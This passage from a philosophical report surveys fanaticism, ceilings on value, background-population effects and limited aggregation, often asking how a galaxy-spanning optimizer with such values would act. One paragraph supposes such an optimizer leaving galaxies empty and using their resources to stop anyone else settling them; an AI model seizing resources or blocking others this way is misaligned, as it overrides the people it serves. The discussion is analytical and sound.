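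Wilkinson thinks Monton's argument is less convincing in morality, because many people act and their gambles average out. A similar reply may apply to an optimizer with many galaxies. If it made an independent gamble with a 0.001% chance of success in each of 20 billion galaxies, it could expect about 200,000 successes. But if it staked all the galaxies on a single such gamble, it would almost certainly lose everything, and Monton's argument would apply fully.

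Dropping every unlikely outcome doesn't work, because sometimes, as with the pile of 100 million pills, every outcome is unlikely. Beckstead and Thomas consider a better version called tail discounting. A person who uses it ignores the very best and very worst results of each option, up to a threshold probability, except to break ties. With a threshold of 0.001%, she would keep common-sense utopia if the chance of a near-best future were 0.0009%, but at 0.0011% she would give up the utopia for that chance if the prize were large enough. Near the threshold, she would also prefer a chance of creating one life to a very slightly smaller chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives.

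Tail discounting also doesn't affect how people weigh small changes to ordinary probabilities. Tarsney makes this point in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) and credits Petra Kosonen with making it too. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of going extinct soon, and an expensive project would reduce this to 49.9999999%. Neither survival nor extinction is a tail outcome, so someone who discounts tails gives the project as much weight as an expected value maximizer would. Most real long shots are like this. A voter, for example, slightly raises her candidate's already substantial chance of winning. According to a forum *Summary* of one of Kosonen's papers, ignoring small probabilities protects people from Pascal's mugger, but Kosonen argues that the far future could still be overwhelmingly important.

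Small risks also add up, as they do for a court system that keeps convicting people who are almost certainly guilty.

### Tarsney's middle position

Tarsney defines anti-fanaticism, the opposite of fanaticism, as the view that rationality forbids giving unlimited weight to small probabilities. To cover cases like the extinction project, an anti-fanatic has to say that some sure improvement is always better than a small enough shift in probability from one outcome to another, however good or bad the two outcomes are.

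He shows that this leads in a circle. His proof can use millions of equally likely states of the world, but four are enough to show the pattern:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After trade 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| After trade 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| After trade 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| After trade 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each trade adds one unit in every state except one, where it causes a large loss. With a million states, each trade would offer an almost certain gain and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. Someone who always accepts a risk that small for a better payoff would make every trade and end up with a sure result worse than the one she started with.

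An anti-fanatic could avoid this conclusion by denying that a better sure outcome is preferable to a worse one, claiming that some outcomes can't be improved, or accepting circular preferences. Tarsney thinks circular preferences are the least implausible of the three options but still a very serious drawback. If an anti-fanatic ignores only probabilities below one in 10¹⁵, a circle would take at least 10¹⁵ steps, which would make her hard to exploit.

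Tarsney thinks a person may have no preference between a sure good and a long shot, so she doesn't have to be a fanatic. She can turn down long shots for a very long time, provided she avoids the last trade that would leave her with a sure loss. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026), he defends this middle position at greater length, arguing that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks but rules out the most comprehensive forms of both fanaticism and anti-fanaticism.

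This leaves less freedom in practice than it seems to. Tarsney argues that anyone who meets a minimal principle of rationality must very often rank options by expected value. He reached a similar conclusion in earlier work using stochastic dominance. The distant galaxy in the rescue example made the gamble dominant, and uncertainty about the rest of the universe could make gambles dominant in real choices too.

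How wide that uncertainty must be depends on the gamble. If the uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very thick tails, a spread of v/ε (the value of the sure option divided by the probability of the prize) is enough when the prize is large enough. The spread is the distance from the middle of the curve to the point with a quarter of the probability above it. For a one-in-a-billion chance to dominate saving one life for certain, the spread must be about a billion lives. That isn't much, given that nobody knows how many inhabited planets there are. Wilkinson reports that Tarsney's argument covers many long shots with a probability of at least one in a billion, and probably some with much smaller probabilities. For a 0.001% gamble against a guaranteed common-sense utopia, the spread must be about 100,000 such utopias, and for a chance of one in 10²⁰, about 10²⁰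 of them. A person who is confident that the universe contains nothing on that scale can refuse the gamble without violating stochastic dominance.

Her choice about humanity's future would therefore depend partly on her beliefs about aliens she will never meet. Wilkinson thinks this kind of dependence is absurd enough to justify accepting fanaticism, while Tarsney's view allows the dependence and thereby avoids fanaticism.

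### Long shots and unlimited values

Under fanaticism, or even a firm commitment to expected value, a linear value can determine decisions long before anyone reaches another star. In the first table of this report, the satiable value was worth at most 100 units and the linear value 10²² units. If the units are comparable, an agent that holds both should give up all of the satiable value for any chance better than one in 10²⁰ of fully achieving the linear one. Small chances of large gains can't favor the satiable value in the same way, because it is never worth more than 100 units.

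The wish to spare insects from suffering works in the same way if each insect counts equally. Suppose a civilization might one day plant a forested planet in each of 10²² star systems, with 5 × 10¹⁷ soil insects on each planet, or 5 × 10³⁹ insects alive at a time. A campaign with a one in 10²⁵ chance of preventing this would spare an expected 5 × 10¹⁴ insects, 500 times as many as a programme certain to spare a trillion. A donor who maximized expected value would fund the campaign, although it would almost certainly achieve nothing.

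People who hold different linear values can have equally strong reasons to work against each other. A project that raised the chance of settling 10²² star systems by one in 10¹⁵ would add an expected ten million living systems. That gain could outweigh all the forests on Earth for someone who values every living world. Someone who values every untouched world would count it as an expected loss of ten million, and she might sacrifice the same forests to stop the project. Both would rely on an estimate of one in 10¹⁵ that nobody could check, and if the project actually made settlement less likely, each would be working against her own value.

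A ceiling on value or a rule against sacrificing what already exists could prevent some of this. Without either, a person might extend the same reasoning to a moral theory she thinks is almost certainly false. On Tarsney's middle view, the woman who has spent thirty years protecting wetlands may continue, even if some project with a minute chance of success has a far higher expected value. But if her uncertainty about the rest of the universe is wide enough for that project to dominate, she can't decline it merely because it will probably fail.

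## Putting a ceiling on value

A ceiling on value would stop tiny chances of enormous goods from outweighing everything else, but it has a drawback that Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. It might also stop a single value from taking over when an optimizer actually controls billions of galaxies. Philosophers have proposed several kinds of ceiling, most of which are weaker than they look.

### Lives that count for less and less

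In 1983 the philosopher Thomas Hurka proposed that each extra happy life makes the world better, but by less and less as the population grows. Yew-Kwang Ng discussed a similar theory in 1989 under the name "Theory X′". The simplest of these variable value views has the formula

V = average welfare × g(n)

Here n is the number of beings who ever exist, and g(n) rises more and more slowly towards a fixed limit. If g(n) were equal to n, V would be total welfare. If g(n) never changed, V would depend only on average welfare, as average utilitarianism holds. A variable value view therefore resembles total utilitarianism when the population is small and average utilitarianism when it is large.

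Suppose g(n) = n/(n + 10¹²) and everyone has a welfare of 1. Going from 10 billion people to 20 billion nearly doubles the value, from 0.0099 to 0.0196. Doubling a population of 10²² adds only 0.00000000005.

This ceiling limits the value that comes from the number of lives, but not from how good they are. If one gigantic mind could become happier in proportion to its resources, average welfare would rise in the same proportion, and the optimizer would give that mind the resources of every galaxy. A more general variable value view replaces average welfare with a function of it, which also limits the value that comes from better lives if the function levels off.

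If every value has a ceiling, an optimizer can divide resources among them with little loss to any. It still won't stop expanding, because another galaxy adds a little value. Suppose an agent values both reefs and forests, and each value follows the curve x/(x + 1,000), where x is the number of star systems devoted to it. If the agent cares a hundred times more about reefs, it gives them about ten systems for every one it gives to forests. With 10²² systems, both values come extremely close to their limits. When both values were linear, the agent gave everything to reefs even if it cared only 1% more about them. If only one value has a ceiling, the agent still gives nearly everything to the other, so ceilings protect minor values only if every value has one.

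### How strangers turn an average into a sum

The background population is all the beings who exist regardless of what we choose, such as past animals or distant aliens. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) proves that when this population is large enough, average utilitarianism and variable value views rank our options as an additive axiology would.

In their example, ten billion people each have a welfare of 1. We can raise them all to 2, or leave them as they are and add n new people at 1.5. Total utilitarians add the new people if n is large enough. Average utilitarians raise the existing people however large n is, because that brings the average to 2, while adding people keeps it below 1.5. The table shows what happens when n is 10¹² and a background population has a welfare of 0.

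| Background lives | Average after raising everyone to 2 | Average after adding 10¹² people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.495 |
| 10⁹ | 1.82 | 1.494 |
| about 3.4 × 10⁹ | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| 10¹⁰ | 1 | 1.48 |
| 10¹⁷ | 0.0000002 | 0.000015 |

Including a few billion background lives greatly lowers the average welfare of ten billion people but hardly affects that of a trillion. Average utilitarians therefore prefer adding the trillion, as total utilitarians do, when there are more than about 3.4 billion background lives. Adding more than a trillion people lowers this threshold slightly, towards 3.3 billion.

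The general result, Theorem 1, uses critical-level utilitarianism, an additive view on which a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above some level c. The score of a population X is

CL(X) = total welfare of X − c × |X|

where |X| is the number of beings in X. Let Z be the background population and let c be its average welfare. Suppose that X has a higher score than Y. Average utilitarians will then also prefer adding X to adding Y if

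|Z| > (|X| × CL(Y) − |Y| × CL(X)) / (CL(X) − CL(Y))

In the example, c is 0, so each score equals total welfare. X has 1.01 × 10¹² people and a score of 1.51 × 10¹², and Y has 10¹⁰ people and a score of 2 × 10¹⁰. The right-hand side is 3.4 × 10⁹.

The theorem holds because adding X to the background Z changes the overall average by CL(X)/(|X| + |Z|). If Z is vastly larger than X and Y, the divisor is almost the same for both, so their ranking depends only on their scores. Each score is a sum over individual lives and has no ceiling.

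Whether average utilitarians want to add people depends on how happy the background population is. If its average welfare were 1.6 instead of 0, each new person at 1.5 would make the world slightly worse, and a trillion of them would do a trillion times as much harm as one. An average utilitarian with the power to fill galaxies might therefore have a strong reason to do so or a strong reason not to, depending on how well the lives of distant strangers go.

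Theorem 2 extends the convergence to variable value views. It gives no threshold, because g(n) can stay almost linear up to any population size. Tarsney and Thomas also find that several theories on which inequality is bad converge with prioritarianism, which is also additive.

They find one exception, a theory that ranks lives from worst to best and gives each life a fixed fraction of the weight of the life below it. With enough background lives at 100, this theory prefers adding two lives at 99 to adding one at 98 and one at 1,000. In some cases, adding one superb life that is slightly worse than the best background lives lowers the population's value by more than any number of even better lives could raise it. They call this the Snobbish Conclusion and think it seems crazy.

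### How many strangers there are

About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived. To estimate the number of past mammals, Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 10¹¹ were alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. That gives at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals. A similar calculation gives 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates over the last 500 million years.

These numbers are far larger than the ten billion people in the example, but they may be small compared with what an optimizer could create. A human population of today's size would add about 10¹⁷ people if it lasted another billion years, and a civilization of digital minds spread across the galaxies might contain 10⁵² lives. Only aliens could make the background population larger than that. The whole universe appears to be at least a hundred times larger than the part we could reach, so if civilizations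 are common, at least 99% of them are beyond our influence.

Tarsney and Thomas calculate how much this matters for preventing extinction. They assume ten billion people alive now with a welfare of 1, 10¹⁷ future people with a welfare of 2 if humanity survives, a 50% risk of extinction, and a background welfare of 0. The table converts their results into the share of present welfare that would be worth giving up to reduce the risk by one in a billion.

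| Theory | Background lives | Share of present welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | 0 | 0.0000002% |
| Average utilitarianism | 10¹³ | 0.0004% |
| Average utilitarianism | 10²⁰ | 2% |
| Critical-level utilitarianism | Any number | 2% |

With 10¹³ background lives, preventing extinction matters two thousand times more to an average utilitarian than it would with none. Making the future population larger would hardly change that figure, because the much smaller background population sets the limit. Past animals on Earth therefore raise the ceiling a lot but don't remove it for an optimizer that could create 10⁵² lives. If there are many other civilizations as large as ours could become, the ceiling disappears in practice.

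The background population would remain large even if a mouse didn't count as a whole member. Counting each past mammal as a fiftieth of a person would leave a background of about 10¹⁶. Weighting by lifespan and number of cortical neurons would reduce it to about 10¹³, still a thousand times the present human population.

Another objection is that we should average only over beings in the part of the future we can affect. This can set people with the same values against each other. Suppose Ann and Ben are both average utilitarians who ignore the past, and Ann acts first. She must create either one person with a welfare of 0, who will die before Ben's turn, or one with a welfare of −1, who will live in Ben's time. Ben will then create either three people at 5 or one at 6. If Ann creates the person at 0, Ben ignores that life and creates one person at 6, so Ann's average is 3. If she creates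 the person at −1, Ben creates three people at 5 because that raises the average more, and Ann's average is 3.5. She therefore creates the person at −1. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5 to this outcome.

Ignoring the past might not shrink the background enough anyway. Most of our choices hardly change how many wild animals will live at each level of welfare over the next century. Those animals include at least 10¹⁴ vertebrates.

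Average utilitarians are also open to manipulation. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that average utilitarians control the Milky Way and total utilitarians control the Andromeda galaxy. The Andromedans could create vast numbers of small creatures with lives close to neutral and send proof to the Milky Way. The average utilitarians would then have to act almost exactly as total utilitarians would.

### A ceiling on the universe, or on our part of it

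Moorhouse and MacAskill look for a ceiling that would make common-sense utopia nearly as good as the best feasible future. The most natural ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe. They argue that such a ceiling makes little difference in practice, because everything humanity could do would add only a tiny amount to the total, and a short enough stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight. Suppose the universe's score is T/(T + K), where T is the total value in it and K is small compared with the value that already exists elsewhere. If there is 150 times as much value elsewhere as we could ever add, the last galaxy we settle will add about 98.7% as much to the score as the first.

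This argument depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose instead that each star system's worth of value halves the remaining distance to the ceiling, however much value the universe already contains. Our first good system then closes half the gap, and our second closes half of what is left. An agent with this value function would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a gamble between a larger future and extinction only if the chance of success was above 50%.

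The curve has a serious drawback, because each additional star system of suffering doubles the gap. A hundred of them would multiply it by about 10³⁰, so a one in 10³⁰ chance of causing that much suffering would outweigh a guaranteed common-sense utopia. An agent with this curve is not fanatical about good outcomes, but it is extremely fanatical about bad ones.

A ceiling could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. It would have to be low enough for us to get close to it with the resources we can reach, or value would again be nearly linear. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such ceilings violate stochastic dominance. To use an invented example, suppose aliens are equally likely to have no flourishing worlds or four, and we have two plans.

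| Plan | We add, if aliens have 0 | We add, if aliens have 4 | Possible totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 6 | 6 | 6 or 10 |
| Uneven | 11 | 2 | 11 or 6 |

The uneven plan gives an equal chance of 6 or 11 flourishing worlds, and the steady plan an equal chance of 6 or 10, so the uneven plan is better for the universe. But if the value of adding d worlds is d/(d + 2), the steady plan scores 0.75 and the uneven plan about 0.67. Someone who follows this rule gives up a chance of an extra flourishing world to make humanity's own contribution more reliable. A person may care about humanity's achievements in this way, but that is hard to describe as caring impartially about how things go.

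### Good star systems and bad ones

A future that fills 10²² star systems will probably contain some misery. Let g be the number of good systems and b the number of bad ones, and let v(x) = x/(x + 1) for positive amounts, with the same curve turned upside down for negative ones. Common-sense utopia, which uses one system, then scores 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish two ways to apply the ceiling:

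- The separate count applies it to the good and the bad before combining them: v(g) − v(b).
- The joint count applies it after subtracting the bad from the good: v(g − b).

The last column of the table applies the simplest variable value formula to the same futures, with a welfare of 1 in good systems and −1 in bad ones.

| Bad systems out of 10²² | Separate count | Joint count | Average × capped size |
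|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| 1 | just under 0.5 | about 1 | about 1 |
| 10 | 0.09 | about 1 | about 1 |
| 1% | about 0 | about 1 | 0.98 |
| One fewer than half | about 0 | 0.67 | about 0 |
| Half | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 51% | about 0 | about −1 | −0.02 |

When good and bad systems are counted separately, a single bad system cuts the score in half. The good systems have almost reached their ceiling, so nearly all of them together are worth only twice as much as the first, and the first bad system subtracts as much as the first good one added. The world's present wealth is about $400 trillion, and one part in 10²² of that is four millionths of a cent. A future that wasted only that fraction of its resources on misery would still score slightly less than half of what was possible.

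The separate count is even stricter if suffering weighs more than happiness or has no limit. Giving suffering a limit leads to a different absurdity. A world with a thousand bad systems and no good ones scores −0.999. Adding a trillion more bad systems would lower the score by less than 0.001, while adding one good system would raise it by 0.5, so doing both would count as an improvement.

The joint count allows for a great deal of misery, but it has what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a "scale tipping" problem. Suppose a million galaxies of suffering are exactly balanced by good galaxies elsewhere. The total is then zero, the same as extinction. Adding a common-sense utopia around one star brings the score to 0.5, as if the suffering had never happened. It is very hard to believe that one happy solar system could make so much difference to a universe like that.

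If suffering has no limit, the joint count also tends to favour extinction. Suppose the worst feasible future is 10,000 times as bad as the best one is good. A chance of just over 0.01% of the worst future would then outweigh the best future, even if the best were otherwise certain.

The variable value formula avoids both problems. One miserable system hardly changes the average, and one happy system can't make up for a universe that is half miserable. However, the formula must ignore the background population, because including it would make the formula nearly linear again. It therefore violates stochastic dominance, as other ceilings on the difference we make do. It also makes a star system full of torture almost irrelevant if enough people elsewhere are happy.

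The formula can even give a higher score for adding misery than for adding happiness, which philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion. If there are already ten systems with a welfare of 1, adding one with a welfare of −1 reduces the score to 0.75, while adding a hundred with a welfare of 0.1 reduces it to 0.18.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that a future can easily be close to the best possible only on a narrow group of views. These views put a low ceiling on the value of the difference humanity makes, and count goods and bads together. The narrowness of the group is little evidence against them, since one of them may still be right. Moorhouse and MacAskill's objections to the views themselves are more convincing.

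### Better for no one and worse for someone

Some arguments for a ceiling come from decision theory and don't depend on intuitions about utopia. According to one standard axiom of expected utility theory, if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is worse than B. If value has no limit, A could be a game with infinite expected value, like the St Petersburg game. Even a tiny chance of playing it would then be better than any finite B, which violates the axiom. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* also cites a proof by the philosopher Vann McGee that agents with unlimited utilities would accept every bet in some infinite series that is certain to lose overall.

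One could meet these demands and still judge worlds by total welfare. *Utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining* suggests maximizing the expected value of a function that always rises with total welfare but never passes a limit. Kosonen (2022) shows in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that any such theory can rank one option above another even though it is better for no one and worse for someone.

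Suppose Alice is the only person affected by a choice, and that society scores a total welfare of x as x/(x + 1). She can have a welfare of 1 for certain, or take a gamble with equal chances of 0.5 and 1.6. The gamble gives her a higher expected welfare, 1.05, but its expected score is 0.47, compared with 0.5 for the certain option.

A defender could reply that Alice might be as risk-averse as the theory is. Kosonen answers by adding other people whom the choice doesn't affect. Suppose the gamble now gives Alice an equal chance of 0.5 and 3, which is better for her even if she is that risk-averse. Many other people will have excellent lives, with a total welfare of 1,000, if she wins, and neutral lives if she loses. Alice's possible gain would come when the score is already near its ceiling, so it would raise the score by only about 0.000002, while her possible loss would lower it by 0.17.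 The theory therefore implies that the gamble should be refused on her behalf, although nobody benefits from the refusal.

The problem doesn't depend on this particular curve. Consider a gamble that is equally likely to raise or lower Alice's welfare by the same amount. If a theory always accepted this gamble, no matter how much welfare already existed, each further gain would be worth at least as much as the one before, so value would have no upper limit. If the theory always rejected the gamble, value would have no lower limit. A theory with both limits must therefore accept the gamble in some worlds and reject it in others, even though how good it is for Alice doesn't depend on how well strangers are doing.

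Defenders of a cap on total value can't use one of the best-known arguments for adding up welfare. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if society and each individual follow expected utility theory, and society never goes against what is better for some and worse for nobody, social value must be a weighted sum of individual values. A capped function of the total isn't such a sum. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) derives uncapped total utilitarianism from related principles, which rely on stochastic dominance and don't require comparing existing with never existing.

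Kosonen notes that average utilitarianism avoids this problem, since an average of limited amounts is also limited. But *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected* (2023) shows that ranking options by their expected average can go against the interests of everybody affected. Suppose Alice is equally likely to be alone in the world or to have nine companions. She is offered a gamble that costs her 1 unit if she is alone and gives her 2 if she isn't. Her expected gain is half a unit, and nobody else is affected. However, her gain would raise the average by only 0.2, while her loss would lower it by 1, so the expected average falls by 0.4.

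Defenders of ceilings can point out that the alternatives have similar problems. Kosonen argues that ignoring very small probabilities also leads to choices that are better for no one and worse for someone, so this objection is no reason to prefer that approach to a ceiling.

### Whether common sense already has a ceiling

Defenders of a ceiling can say it only describes what most of us already think. A theory that gives common-sense utopia 10⁻²² of the available value needs very strong arguments, and the objections to ceilings involve cases at least as far from ordinary life. People also refuse much less extreme gambles. Few would risk a certain common-sense utopia for a 20% chance of ten of them, with extinction otherwise, even though the gamble has twice the expected value on a linear view. On the curve x/(x + 1), the gamble is worth 0.18 and the certain utopia 0.5.

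But a person may refuse the gamble because extinction would kill everyone now alive. Suppose instead that nobody who already exists is at risk. A machine will create flourishing societies in a distant galaxy, and she can choose either one society for certain or a 20% chance of ten. If she still chooses the certain one, a ceiling might explain her choice. If she now prefers the gamble, she probably refused the earlier one out of loyalty to people who already exist, and a rule against sacrificing them would express that loyalty better than a ceiling.

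Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* rejects attempts to score futures, including MacAskill's Saturationism, which treats possible kinds of experience as a map to measure and score. It argues that value comes from people working out for themselves what is worth caring about, and that no planner can collect that knowledge in advance. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know the best use of a galaxy, but it leaves open whether the discoveries people make in a billionth galaxy matter less than those they make in the first.

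A limit on how bad suffering can be is also much less intuitive than a limit on how good happiness can be. A person who thinks a second galaxy of happy people would add little is unlikely to think that two galaxies of torture would be only slightly worse than one. If she counts good and bad separately, with a low ceiling on the good and no limit on the bad, preventing suffering will dominate instead. Once an optimizer with her values had built one or two flourishing solar systems, building more would add very little value, and each would carry some risk of misery. The optimizer would probably leave nearly all the other galaxies empty, and it might use their resources to stop anyone else from settling them.

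## Refusing to add up small claims

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a man called Jones who has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Fallen equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, which would interrupt the broadcast of a football match that millions of people are watching. The match has an hour left, and his injury won't get worse if they wait. Most people think the rescuers should free him at once, however large the audience is.

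Suppose that Jones would lose 1,000 units of welfare by waiting and that each viewer would lose 0.01 by missing part of the match. If more than 100,000 people are watching, total welfare is higher if Jones waits. A ceiling on total value wouldn't help him, because if value always rises with total welfare, it ranks outcomes in the same order as total welfare does when there is no risk. To protect Jones, one has to avoid adding up the viewers' small losses and weighing the sum against his.

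Limited aggregation allows people to add up small claims when weighing them against other small claims, but not against much larger ones. The millionth viewer's loss matters as much as the first viewer's, but none of the viewers' losses count against an hour of agony.

### Which claims count

Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, calls the most influential version the relevance view. The philosopher Frances Kamm defends a form of it on which some gains and losses are too small to enter a decision when other people have much more at stake. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turns the idea into a procedure:

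1. Everyone whose wellbeing is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if it is impossible to satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the help would benefit the person, and the worse off she would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
5. The right choice is the one that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

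This procedure can favour saving many people from being permanently bedridden over saving one person from death, but it never favours sparing people a very minor harm over saving a life.

Suppose an agent can either help one person or spare 10¹² insects a minor discomfort. Each insect's claim has a strength of 0.01, and a claim is relevant if it is at least a thousandth as strong as the strongest competing claim. The insects' claims add up to 10¹⁰.

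| The person faces | Strength of her claim | Weakest relevant claim | The agent helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | The person |
| A broken leg | 10,000 | 10 | The person |
| A mild headache | 1 | 0.001 | The insects |

Adding more insects would not change the first two rows, but raising the estimate of what each insect feels could. If each insect faced an agonising death and had a claim of 2,000, just 501 of them would outweigh the person's life. The view therefore prevents large numbers of insects from outweighing a person only if each insect's claim is small enough, which is uncertain.

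Kamm argues that considering a trivial claim would disrespect someone whose life is at stake. *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2017) argues that a person's claim should count only if we could sympathize with her wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. We can sympathize with a woman who won't give up her legs to save a stranger, but not with one who won't accept a headache to do so.

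Defenders also point out that people are separate. No viewer loses more than fifteen minutes of football, and nobody experiences the sum of these losses. *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons* objects that people who refuse to add don't separately want each person to do well. This objection has some force, since someone who cared about each viewer for that viewer's own sake would have another reason to keep the match on for every viewer added. A defender can agree that these reasons exist and still deny that they combine against Jones.

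### From headaches to a death

Norcross (1997) argues in *Comparing Harms* that enough mild headaches are worse than a death. Enough mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, and enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle. Similar steps lead through increasingly bad injuries to severe mutilation, and enough mutilations are worse than one death. The conclusion follows if "worse than" is transitive.

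Anyone who rejects this conclusion must reject a step in the argument or deny that "better than" is transitive. Rejecting the last step means believing that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every other sentient being in the universe. Norcross thinks rejecting an earlier step, between lesser harms, would be even less plausible. If "better than" isn't transitive, one death could be better than a million broken legs, a million broken legs better than ten billion headaches, and ten billion headaches better than one death. Someone who had to choose among these outcomes would then have no best option.

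The best reply is that the relevance view is about whom to help, not which outcome is worse. Suppose rescuers can help only one of three groups: one dying person, a million people with broken legs, or ten billion people with headaches. The headaches are irrelevant because they compete with a death. If broken legs are relevant to a death, the rescuers should help the million people with broken legs.

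However, if the dying person weren't there, they should help the people with headaches instead. His presence changes which of the other two groups gets help, even though he dies either way. Kamm and Voorhoeve answer that letting him die to cure headaches would be disrespectful, but letting him die to prevent far more serious injuries would not. Tomlin, who criticises the relevance view on other grounds, finds this convincing.

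The reply would not help an optimizer that maximizes a value function, because the numbers such a function assigns can't form a cycle. An optimizer that followed the relevance view would have to check, for each choice, which claims were competing.

### Changing the groups

Tomlin's own objection is that "the strongest claim that competes with it" can be read in two ways, both of which lead to strange results. In his examples, saving ten people from a severe impairment outweighs saving one from death, and a mild impairment is relevant to a severe one but not to death.

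On one reading, we decide whether a claim is relevant by comparing it with the strongest claim on the other side. Suppose that ten people facing severe impairment narrowly outweigh one dying person. We then add one person facing mild impairment to the dying person's side and a billion such people to the other. The billion claims are irrelevant because they are compared with a death. The single claim is compared only with severe impairments, so it is relevant and could change the decision in favour of the dying person's side.

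On the other reading, we compare each claim with the strongest claim on either side. For example, a lifeboat crew is on its way to save 100 people from mild impairment, because this outweighs saving ten others from severe impairment. The crew then learns that someone else in the larger group is dying. Mild impairments are irrelevant next to a death, so they no longer count. The ten severe impairments outweigh the one death, so the crew must turn the boat around. In *The relevance view*, Mann defends the first reading against Tomlin.

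The philosopher Joe Horton raised a related problem in 2018. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, illustrates it with hospital wards:

| Choice | One side | Other side | Side to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair of wards | 1 death | 5 lost limbs | The 5 limbs |
| Second pair of wards | 100 cases of paraplegia | 1,000 lost fingers | The 1,000 fingers |
| Wards merged | 1 death and 100 cases of paraplegia | 5 lost limbs and 1,000 lost fingers | The death and the paraplegia |

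Merging the wards turns both losing groups into winners. Hart explains this by matching each claim with the closest relevant claim on the other side. After the merger, the five lost limbs are matched with cases of paraplegia, which are more serious, so no limbs are left to outweigh the death, and lost fingers are irrelevant to a death.

Hart shows that no form of limited aggregation can avoid such reversals. If the hospital had first paired the death with the fingers and the paraplegia with the limbs, the same two groups would have won both times. He compares this to a football team that wins because its players work well together, even though each is weaker than his direct opponent. A claim's force can likewise depend on which other claims are present.

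Matching claims in this way also solves Tomlin's two cases. In the first, the added person's claim and one of the billion equal claims cancel out, so the original decision stands. In the second, the 100 people alone outweigh the ten, so the boat keeps going. Limited aggregation can therefore avoid the worst verdicts, but its results still depend on what counts as a single choice.

Hart's test is whether a choice in one place restricts the choices available in another. Suppose a person is dying on one planet and people on a million other planets have headaches. If an optimizer supplies them all from one stock of medicine, the dying person's claim makes every headache irrelevant. If each planet has its own stock and the optimizer can't move medicine between planets, it should treat the headaches.

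### Three days on the islands

Splitting a choice over several days can cause similar trouble. In *Aggregation and Reductio*, Wu imagines a person who can help one of two islands each day for three days. The example uses a version of limited aggregation in which 20 arms outweigh one life and 20 fingers outweigh one arm, but no number of fingers outweighs a life.

| Day | First island | Second island | Better choice that day |
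|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives | 40 arms | Second |
| Tuesday | 80 arms | 1,600 fingers | Second |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers | 1 life | Second |

If she makes the better choice each day, she saves one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. Choosing the first island each day would save twice as many of each.

Wu replies that this is a contradiction only if she must both judge each day's choice separately and follow the best overall plan. Other common moral views conflict with that combination too. On one such view, a woman needn't give up a tiny fraction of a cent so that a stranger gains a dollar, but she should give up a whole dollar, the sum of countless such fractions, if countless strangers would each gain a dollar.

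Following the best plan saves twice as many people, but it makes her duty on Monday depend on whether she will live until Wednesday. That is odd, though it seems easier to accept than saving only half the people she could. An optimizer that plans across billions of years has even more reason to follow a plan, because it could repeat the loss many times if it judged each choice separately.

### Large harms at tiny probabilities

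A small chance of death might count as a small claim because the chance is small, or as a large one because death is serious. In *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) uses such chances to argue again that headaches can outweigh a death. He argues that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which would kill five of them on average. It is also better for them to run that risk than for each to have a headache for a day. One death is therefore better than five million headaches. In *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, Dougherty (2013) similarly argues that someone who repeatedly exposes people to tiny risks to cure their headaches will probably kill somebody eventually.

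A defender of limited aggregation can reject Norcross's first step by judging claims *ex ante*, according to each person's prospects before anyone knows who will suffer. One person's certain death is then a far stronger claim than anyone's one-in-a-million risk. *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views* (Heikkinen 2022) supports this approach with an example based on Johann Frick's work. One vaccine would leave each of a million children with a 1% risk of death. Another would certainly kill 10,000 identifiable children and save the rest. About 10,000 children die either way, but the first vaccine seems better because nobody faces certain death.

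The alternative is to judge claims *ex post*, according to what the people who end up suffering will lose, discounted by the chance that this happens. *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran 2022) applies both approaches to a philanthropist, Arthur, who can either save ten patients who will otherwise die or fund research on AI safety. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in a country of 100 million people, so on average it would save 50 lives.

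*Ex ante*, each citizen's chance of survival improves by only one in two million. Curran compares this with a man who can save a choking child by crossing a road, at a very small risk to his own life. He must cross, which suggests that a tiny risk of death is irrelevant when someone else faces near-certain death. The citizens' claims therefore don't count against the patients', and Arthur should save the ten.

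Judging *ex post* also favours saving the ten patients, because either everyone dies or nobody does. Arthur therefore has to discount each of the 100 million possible deaths by 99.99995%, which makes each claim tiny again. If each citizen's risk were independent, judging *ex post* would favour the research instead, because Arthur could then expect it to prevent about 50 deaths.

### What this means for future generations

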